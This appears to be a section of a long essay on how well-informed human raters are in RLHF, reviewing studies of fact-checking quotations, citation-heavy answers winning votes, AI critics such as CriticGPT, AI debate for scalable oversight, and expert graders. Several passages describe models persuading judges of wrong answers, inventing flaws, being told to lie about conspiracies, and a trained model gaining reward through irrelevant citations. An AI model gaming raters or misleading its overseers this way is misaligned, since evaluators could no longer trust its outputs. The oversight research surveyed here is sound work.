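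Only the search results with selected quotations raised raters' overall accuracy. They helped when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. The search results alone took raters the longest and made little difference, so selecting the important passages for raters seems to have been what helped.

Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict to the quotations produced the highest accuracy on sentences the fact-checker had right, but it also caused over-reliance. When the fact-checker was wrong, raters who saw all three were right only about 45% of the time, as inferred from their overall accuracy of 69.8%. Under-reliance never disappeared, since even these raters misjudged 14% of the sentences on which the verdict was right.

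These figures give a rough idea of when a verdict is worth showing. Let q be the share of sentences that the fact-checker gets right. Compared with quotations alone, adding the reasoning and verdict gains about 7 points on those sentences and loses about 19 on the rest, so it raises accuracy only if

7q > 19(1 − q),

which means q must be above about 73%. On the 280 uncertain sentences it was 60.5%. On sentences where the fact-checker was usually right, showing the verdict might help, but there the company could simply use the verdict and skip the rater.

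The quotations may have been useful even when the verdict was wrong, because the fact-checker sometimes found the right page but drew the wrong conclusion. Si and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and that his body was taken to New York for burial, then gave details confirming both. Some people noticed the contradiction and answered correctly. Jain and colleagues note that they judged the fact-checker by its final verdict, without checking whether its evidence was sound.

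The six-point gain could be due to chance, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. The p-value for quotations was 0.023, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if quotations did nothing. If all nine kinds of help were useless and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 19%. The evidence is stronger for the gain on sentences that the fact-checker got right, which had a p-value of 0.009.

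All the raters who had help read warnings that it could be misleading, but this didn't prevent over-reliance. Neither did a bonus in a separate test, where raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. They did no better overall, and those who saw a wrong verdict still did worse than those who had no help.

### Practice

The researchers then collected more ratings on the uncertain sentences from people who had the search results and quotations. On the 280 sentences, single ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts 84.5%. Combining these majority verdicts with the fact-checker's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two points higher than with the unassisted raters of the first wave.

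Part of that two-point difference probably came from practice, a possibility the researchers mention. They had opened the new round to everyone who took part earlier, so they were comparing people who had experience of the task to people who were mostly new to it.

A third wave tested experienced raters with and without help. Without help, their individual ratings were correct 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were correct 74.1% of the time, about the same as the raters who had used quotations in the previous wave. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Combining the fact-checker's verdicts with the raters' majority verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy without quotations and 90.5% with them. Showing raters everything, including the fact-checker's verdict and confidence score, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain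 sentences to 70.0%.

So practice seems to have taught raters to find for themselves much of the evidence that the selected quotations had given them. This suggests that the first raters made mistakes partly because they didn't know how to find facts that were available to them. A company could help raters get those facts either by showing them good quotations or by training them and keeping them on. The raters who stayed may also have been more motivated, in which case practice explains less of the improvement.

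Neither method would help with the sentences that no person sees. At the cut-off of 0.62, the company accepts the fact-checker's verdict on 1,638 sentences, and the published figures imply that about 125 of those verdicts are wrong. Even if raters made no mistakes on the other 280, overall accuracy would reach only about 93.5%. At an overall accuracy of 91.3%, about three-quarters of the errors are ones that the fact-checker made with some confidence and no rater could correct.

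### Citations that nobody opens

Jain's raters checked only one sentence at a time, about 15 an hour in the round with quotations. Someone comparing two long answers may notice only that one has more links.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks on a public website where people type a question, receive answers from two anonymous models that can search the web, and vote for the one they prefer. The researchers added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley–Terry model and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

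For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. Either coefficient means that, between two equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead on the researchers' scale would win about 57% of the time.

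This doesn't prove that people voted for the answers because of the irrelevant citations. Answers that contain them may be better in other ways, and the language model that checked the pages may have made mistakes. The voters were also ordinary users who hadn't been told to check anything. But the finding is consistent with the worry about WebGPT, since a model trained on votes like these could improve its score by adding links that don't support its answers.

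The voters had asked the questions themselves, so they knew context that a paid rater lacks, but this didn't make them good judges of sources. After adjusting for the number of citations, answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others, and answers that cited social media or community blogs did slightly better. Wikipedia may have been a poor source for some of these questions, though. The researchers note that many of its articles are long and broad, and that it is poorly suited to questions about recent news.

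People's sense of having learned something can also mislead them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that was told to argue for or against the theory and allowed to lie. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative than those who heard the case against it, and they came away trusting AI more. They weren't rating answers for training, but a company that asked its raters which answer was more informative could run into the same problem.

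### How much of full information this supplies

The accuracy figures in the DeepMind experiments measure agreement with careful, trained fact-checkers, so shared ignorance can distort them too. If all three fact-checkers relied on the same mistaken web page, the gold label would be wrong, and a rater who knew better would be scored as incorrect.

The instructions to raters also defined a claim as accurate if there was no reputable evidence against it, and an opinion or recommendation as accurate if it was "reasonable and widely held". This is a sensible rule for people with a search engine and a few minutes. But Firth's observer would know whether a claim was true even if nobody had published anything about it, and on Firth's theory a widely held opinion can be wrong.

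Sometimes raters can't find the evidence they need. Menick and colleagues mention the claim that no American president was ever an AI researcher, which is easy to believe but hard to prove with a short quotation. No web page would show whether an assistant had moved a dental appointment. Menick and colleagues also doubt that a list of approved sources would solve the problem of bad ones, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject.

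Jain and colleagues had raters judge sentences rather than whole replies because reliable gold labels were easier to get that way. One of their samples was the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". Checking each such sentence would be slow in ordinary rating work. At four minutes per sentence, a rater would need 80 minutes to check two ten-sentence answers.

It would also leave out most of what makes one answer better than another. In the care home example, a search could find research on how people with dementia usually settle into a home, but it couldn't show whether this father would settle or how much weight his daughter should give her promise.

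In the ibuprofen comparison, a rater who suspected that the model had made up the cautious answer's warning about kidneys could read a quotation from a medical source confirming it. This might change her choice, even though she still wouldn't know that the man takes a diuretic.

If both answers had left out the warning, the quotations would be much less useful, because a fact-checker looks for evidence on the sentences it is given, and none of them would mention the interaction.

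## AI critiques and debate as help for raters

Quotations can help a rater check whether a sentence in an answer is true, but they don't show her what the answer left out. A language model could identify omissions in a critique, a list of an output's flaws. If neither answer about ibuprofen mentioned the interaction with lisinopril, the model might point this out, and a rater who had never heard of the interaction could look it up. She might still choose the same answer, because both would have the same flaw. She would probably switch if only the answer she hadn't chosen advised the man to ask a pharmacist.

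### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to point out flaws in such summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

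The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. To check whether the extra flaws were real, the researchers had people write some of the summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw. People without help found 27% of these planted flaws, and people with help found 45%. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of those from people with help and 73% from people without it, so people with help listed more flaws, and their lists were about as reliable.

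The critiques also lowered people's average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. They also had the original text, so they could check a critique against it. Saunders and colleagues first tried having people compare answers, as raters do in RLHF, but found that task harder to work with. Their results therefore don't show how often critiques would change a rater's choice between two outputs.

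### CriticGPT and its invented flaws

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find bugs in computer code written by ChatGPT. In one example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's address began with those characters, so files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT pointed this out, and a programmer could confirm it in seconds.

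OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, which raised the information problem again, since a contractor may not notice that a critique has missed a serious bug. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The same contractors then compared critiques of that code, so they already knew the fact most likely to change their verdict. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

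CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Other contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would be best for RLHF. When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by contractors working alone.

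These contractors could run the code to see whether a bug was real, but the rater with the ibuprofen answers has no such test. If a critique falsely claimed that doctors no longer worry about ibuprofen and the kidneys, she might drop the cautious answer, because she would have to look the claim up to refute it.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. They used a simpler version that wrote one critique of each answer instead of choosing the best of many drafts. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique in front of them, and in 24% of these cases they said the problem substantially lowered their rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't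 quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and some reviewers may have believed an invented problem. Even so, the first contractors had probably missed many real problems.

The researchers didn't test whether training a model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help would improve it, because this would have been too expensive. They warn that critics may introduce new biases. If one critic helps every rater, asking more raters won't average these biases away.

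### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two equally capable AI models to argue for opposite answers to a question and criticise each other's arguments. A person who knew less than the models would judge which was right, and training would reward the winner. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, the models should learn that telling the truth is the best way to win.

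Researchers first tested this with human debaters and difficult questions about long science-fiction stories. The stories are fictional, so a judge who hasn't read one can rarely guess the answer. For each question, the debaters defended the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for each answer and pick out supporting quotations. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the story. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't. A second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. The arguments again made no significant difference.

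In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges couldn't read the story being debated. They saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. In a comparison set-up called consultancy, other judges questioned a single advocate who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. The researchers regard consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one model tries to persuade a person who can't tell whether it is right.

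A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models and kept the hidden stories and verified quotations. The table shows how often human judges chose the correct answer. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

| Experiment | Who argued | What judges saw of the story | No arguments | One advocate | Debate |
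|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Hired writers | Quotations, and the full text for up to five minutes | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly skilled debaters | Quotations only | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

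### Why hidden information mattered

Debate helped in the experiments where the debaters had read the story and the judges couldn't. In that setup, a debate shows the judge a few relevant passages she couldn't otherwise see. When she can search the text herself, the debaters' arguments add less, and the argument for the wrong answer may mislead her. Debate didn't improve accuracy in the Google DeepMind experiments, where raters could search the web.

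Who picks the passages a judge sees matters more than how many there are. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges saw about 3.5% of the story on average. Judges who questioned a single human advocate saw 5.8% and still did worse. In 52% of their mistakes, they had failed to get an advocate who was defending the wrong answer to reveal the key evidence. An opponent who had read the story would have had an incentive to quote that evidence.

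The same study suggests that debaters need to be skilled for debate to help judges. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent's points, and judges did no better when two copies of it debated than when one argued alone. GPT-4 was also less able than humans to mislead judges, who still chose correctly 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human did.

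Khan and colleagues also made models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted would best convince a judge. As the arguments became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard only a single advocate. The judges in this part of the study were language models, so people might react differently. The result is still a warning about RLHF, which also selects outputs that judges find convincing, usually with nobody arguing against them.

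*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, using weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat the single advocate on every task. But according to a later summary of this work, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

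### Human judges with nothing hidden

Raters can often search the web and may already have an opinion, so they usually aren't in the position of someone who hasn't read a story. In the experiment with human debaters, by contrast, nearly all the judges began with no view about which answer was right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a trial in which judges with strong and differing beliefs assessed claims about COVID-19 after either an AI debate or a conversation with a single AI advocate. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. According to the title, debate helped the judges assess them.

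*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger trial, with 507 people divided between five set-ups. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for instance that no supersonic airliner had ever existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued about a more specific claim. The two copies had no privileged text to quote from, and the procedure included no tool for verifying quotations.

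People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single advocate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. It matches 53 correct answers out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points lower than the single-advocate group, so it had more room to improve. The final nine-point gap between the groups could easily be chance with so few people.

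Having several judges vote after reading the debates improved accuracy, up to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes had more weight. Letting them discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy further. A company could also keep only the judgements that people were very confident about. In the combined debate data, this would have raised accuracy from 61% to 75% but discarded nearly three-quarters of the judgements.

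Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. After debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. So developers can't assume that debate will help AI judges as it helped human judges.

### Claims the rater has to take on trust

When a critic or debater makes a claim that a rater can't check, she has to decide whether to believe it. Khan and colleagues stress that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a model defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story couldn't tell.

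A critique is therefore most useful when it directs the rater to something she can check. She can look up whether ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril, but she can't look up whether this man takes a diuretic. If a critic said he probably does, because so many people on lisinopril do, she could at best check the statistic.

A rater may also get a check wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a person who questions a language model over several rounds, and it bases its guarantees on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 10% and 5%, a false claim survives one check at most 15% of the time and three independent checks at most 0.15³, or about 0.3%, of the time. But a rater who misunderstands what a medical page means by "renal impairment" will probably make the same mistake on the next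 two pages, so her three checks would be little more reliable than one.

### When the critic makes the same mistake

In both OpenAI studies, the critic was closely related to the model it criticised. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write both the summaries and the critiques. McAleese and colleagues started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model.

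Saunders and colleagues point out one advantage of having a model critique its own summaries, which is that the critic has any information the writer had for recognising a mistake. However, they found that their models could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to say what the flaw was, and they saw no clear sign that this gap closes in larger models. If a mistake comes from something the model has wrong, its critique won't mention it.

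In the confident-answer example, a critic could change which answer the rater should choose. Of 100 confident answers, 60 are right, and a rater should choose one over the hedged answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. Suppose a critic finds the flaw in 70% of the wrong answers and never reports a flaw that isn't there. That leaves 60 right answers and 12 wrong ones without criticism, so an uncriticized answer is right 83% of the time and the rater should choose it.

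Now suppose the critic shares the errors behind half of the wrong answers. It can find flaws only in the other 20, and it catches 14 of them. An answer that passes is right only 70% of the time (60 out of 86), so the rater should choose the hedged one. If she thinks the critic is independent, she will choose the confident answer anyway. Training on her choices would discourage the 14 errors the critic caught and reward the 20 it could not catch.

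One proposed way to reduce the problem is to give the assistants opposed incentives, as in debate. A model that wins by exposing its opponent's mistakes has a reason to look for them, but it can't expose a mistake it doesn't detect. Khan et al. and Carro et al. both had copies of the same model debate each other. If that model had no information about how ibuprofen affects people on lisinopril, its two copies would probably argue about tone and length.

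Some questions may also be too complicated for a judge to follow the best arguments on either side. Michael and colleagues hope that judges would then at least say they are unsure. But in their human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

Verbatim quotations don't depend on the model being right, because the words come from another source. The model can still quote an unrepresentative source, such as a study that later studies failed to replicate, but in a debate its opponent could quote those later studies.

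A company could also use a critic from a different developer. Carro and colleagues' tests with AI judges give some indirect support for this. They had panels of seven models read a debate and then discuss it. When the panel combined different models playing different people, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, and copies in the minority with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer corrected it. However, the researchers didn't test critics in the same way. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text, so a different developer's critic may still make some of the same errors.

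### An adviser that keeps the person's own values

Critics and debaters help a rater judge someone else's question, whereas the artificial moral advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed would help people with their own questions. They describe it as a quasi-relativistic version of Firth's observer. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, as Firth required, but it would start from the user's principles. Two people with different principles could therefore get different advice about the same act, while Firth's observer would have the same reaction to it whoever asked.

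Giubilini and Savulescu argue that an artificial moral adviser would strengthen people's autonomy, because it would make up for the limits of human psychology and leave the choice of values to the user. They also expect it to help people reach reflective equilibrium, in which someone's general principles fit her judgements about particular cases. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also takes account of rival moral theories. Researchers have since begun to build such advisers, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes one made from several language models.

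Such an adviser could be very useful in reminding a rater that she preferred the cautious answer when she judged a nearly identical question yesterday, and asking what was different today. Its loyalty to her values would be less suitable. If she believes that nobody should ever break a promise to a parent, the adviser would give her well-informed support for telling the daughter to keep her father at home. But the rater has to judge which answer serves the daughter, who may weigh the promise differently.

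Critiques and debate can make a rater better informed, or just give her better advice. Suppose a critique contains only a warning that the friendly ibuprofen answer is dangerous, and the rater switches because the critic is usually right. She makes the better choice but learns almost nothing about the drugs. If she instead reads an explanation of the interaction and confirms it on a medical page, she moves a little closer to Firth's observer.

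A rater who understands the interaction and one who only follows the AI critic record the same choice when the critic is right. If the critic is wrong, the first rater may notice that the critique contradicts what she read, while the second will repeat the mistake. A rater who always follows the critic also adds no information beyond the critic's verdict.

To test whether debates inform people, Carro and colleagues had a separate group read a debate on one claim and then judge another claim on the same topic. For example, someone who read about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s might have to judge a claim about a crash in 2000. This group was right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who judged the claim they had read about. But the result wasn't significantly better than guessing, so it doesn't establish that the debates informed people.

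In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) discuss a similar risk, that people who rely on a machine's moral advice will lose the skill of judging for themselves. They argue that advisers improve people's motives by inspiring them to act well, and that telling them what to do isn't enough. A company mainly needs its raters to choose correctly, so it may care less about their motives. But it should still care about their skill, because it relies on the same people to notice when the critic is wrong.

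The daughter in the care home example would also have an advantage over any rater. An adviser could ask her whether her father remembers the promise, and she could answer. A critic can point out to a rater that neither answer includes this question, but the rater still won't know whether he remembers.

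## Using domain experts as raters

A company can also hire raters who already know the subject. A pharmacist comparing the two ibuprofen answers wouldn't need a search engine or a critic to know that the drug can strain the kidneys of someone on lisinopril, and she would notice if neither answer mentioned this.

In Firth's terms, the expert rater knows more of the non-ethical facts in one field. She is also better at seeing which other facts matter, and one of the first things she would want to know is whether the man takes a diuretic. She can't ask him, but she can make a good guess, because doctors often prescribe a diuretic with lisinopril. She may therefore prefer the cautious answer.

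From her training she knows little else about him or what happened to him afterwards, and it covers only her own subject. If the cautious answer also recommended stretches for his back, she would be in the same position as the Gemini contractors who rated prompts outside their fields, but the company would still record her one overall choice as a pharmacist's verdict.

### How often doctors agree

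OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries to build HealthBench (2025), which tests how well models respond in conversations about health. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote the rubrics, or lists of criteria, for judging responses. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the benchmark's physicians on whether a response met a criterion. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians judged the same response on the same criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

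Overall, the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two raters who each marked 77% at random would disagree about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians disagreed less often than that, but still often for people with the same training reading the same text. If every case had a correct verdict, one of the two physicians was wrong each time they disagreed, so at least about 11% of the individual judgements were wrong. The true figure could be higher, because both physicians could have been wrong in cases where they agreed.

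Dismissing a few bad graders would hardly help. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. Differences in how strict individual physicians were accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgements and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case and how a particular doctor read it. Some of that 81.8% may be inconsistency within each doctor. In an earlier study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who examined the same samples of abnormal breast tissue twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

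Graders disagreed more often when information was missing. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by what was uncertain about them. Graders split in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or written something ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer. Perhaps doctors who know that the evidence is unsettled agree that a response should admit it, but when they don't know whether a patient is pregnant, each pictures a different patient.

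This supports the idea that raters disagree less when they have the facts, in this case facts that a medical degree doesn't supply. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it might remain even if every user described their situation fully.

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed more or less often when grading within their own specialty. The test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the kinds of cases that physician had graded. It leaves open whether a cardiologist is a better rater than a family doctor on questions about the heart.

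### Blind comparisons by professionals

The HealthBench graders checked one criterion at a time, whereas RLHF raters choose between whole outputs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals make that kind of choice for *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of how well models do paid work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished piece of work such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet.

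For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation as the human professional read the request and files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested in 2025, produced work they rated as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. Professionals took 109 minutes to grade a task the first time, compared with an estimated 404 minutes to do it from scratch. At median wages for the occupations, those 109 minutes cost about $86, so 10,000 such comparisons would cost $860,000, more than Lambert's entire sample contract. Chatbot answers are shorter than most of this work and would take less time to compare, but experts' time is still expensive.

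Despite their time and experience, two professionals who graded the same work agreed only 71% of the time. WebGPT's raters, who were less specialised and much quicker, agreed 73% of the time on the same measure. But they were judging short answers with quotations attached, so the comparison doesn't show that expertise is useless. Some of the professionals' disagreement must also come from the work being close in quality, since agreement was highest for the weakest models.

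A rough calculation shows how accurate such a professional might be. Suppose that one piece of work is always better, that there are no ties, and that each professional picks the better one with probability p, independently of the others. Two of them then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which equals 0.71 when p is about 0.82. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. A company could therefore buy more accuracy by paying for more experts, provided that they don't all make the same mistakes.

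The professionals had more context than most raters. Graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified, and the attached files contained much of what they needed to know about the job. OpenAI excluded work that depends on talking to people or on private information. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to find the data. Real requests are often more like the shortened prompts, and a grader who sees only a shortened prompt, like the model, has to guess what the client wanted.

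Professionals may also have guessed which work came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Nobody sent any of the work to a client, so the graders judged a legal memo or a budget by how it looked to them as experienced professionals. When OpenAI asked other professionals to review cases where graders had preferred a person's work to GPT-5's, they favored GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings.

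### Errors that experts missed

A majority vote among experts helps only with errors that some of them would catch. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model changes the code to fix a described fault, and automated tests, which serve as the gold label, check whether the change works. OpenAI made the set in 2024 by having three experienced engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and then removing the unfair ones.

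*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems. In one, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In others, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

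That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole set, that three engineers had approved. The remaining 362 probably contain fewer flaws, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model kept failing. Like the raters who learned whether the television had 8K, the auditors had the benefit of hindsight, because they knew about these failures and the original reviewers didn't. To see that a test is too strict, an engineer has to think of a correct solution that it would reject, which is much easier once somebody has noticed that good solutions are failing.

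OpenAI then recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated AI filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken, while a researcher working with AI agents marked 200. The engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

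Mathematicians fared no better with FrontierMath, a set of problems that they wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. As with SWE-Bench Pro, AI helped to find the errors. In May, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow.

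The blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the first sample problem Epoch AI published made no sense as stated. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that it contained a nonsensical formula. Apparently no reader had reported the error before.

Writing a problem that takes days to solve is harder than comparing two answers, so raters with the same expertise wouldn't necessarily be wrong 42% of the time. The errors matter to raters mainly because companies use problems like these to judge whether raters and models are right. A mathematician who correctly solved a faulty problem would be marked wrong, and a model trained on the answer key would lose reward for giving the correct answer.

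Many chatbot answers also need more than one kind of expert. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied whether a user's complaint helps a model correct its answer. They had a model plant errors in answers to difficult questions, mainly about code and mathematics, and write complaints a user might make. Other models then revised the answers with or without the complaint, and an AI judge decided whether each revision had fixed the error.

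Two people, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, checked samples of this work. They checked 110 revisions for planted errors and marked 16 as "unfamiliar" because they didn't know enough about the topic. They also couldn't guarantee that the revisions hadn't introduced new errors. The researchers decided against having people choose between the two revisions of each answer, as raters do in RLHF, because the texts were too long to follow in detail and covered too many subjects.

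The complaints, however, were useful. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the planted errors with them and 86.3% without them. On real conversations the figures were 89% and 70%, but these are less reliable because the AI judge's verdicts matched people's poorly there. A user who replies that the recipe was supposed to serve six has supplied a fact that a professional chef couldn't have known. AI judges often missed the benefit. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed a planted error, a stronger model preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time.

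### Proofs that a program can check

Models now produce some work faster than experts can review it. OpenAI released over 700 mathematical proofs in October 2026 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*). According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026), OpenAI warned that the results it hadn't put into machine-checkable form could contain errors. If a specialist needed a week for each proof, 700 would take one person more than 13 years, and nobody is a specialist in all the fields involved. OpenAI had acknowledged earlier that year that it is hard to establish whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

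Mathematicians can avoid much of this work with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Someone translates the theorem's statement into Lean. The proof is then a series of steps, and a program checks that each one follows from earlier steps or from results already in Lean's library. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds, so the confident tone that misled Hosking's crowdworkers has no effect.

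A rater who can't follow the proof can still find out that the theorem is true, as long as she can rely on the checking program to work and on the Lean statement to mean what the mathematician meant. Errors in the translation are easy to make. For example, if a programmer declares n to be a natural number, Lean treats n − 5 as 0 when n is 3. The equation n − 5 + 5 = n looks obviously true, but it fails in this case because the left side is 5.

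Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that depends on such translations. It consists of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. A Google project had already translated 50 of the statements, and AI translated the other 18. Epoch AI's staff say they aren't Lean experts and are looking for experts to review the statements. Because the statements are short, reviewing them is far less work than checking the proofs.

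Writing proofs in Lean can take an enormous amount of work. When an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, the ordinary proof filled 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. On Epoch AI's test, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none.

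Companies already use this kind of check. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people wrote up the arguments as manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then produced a Lean version of each.

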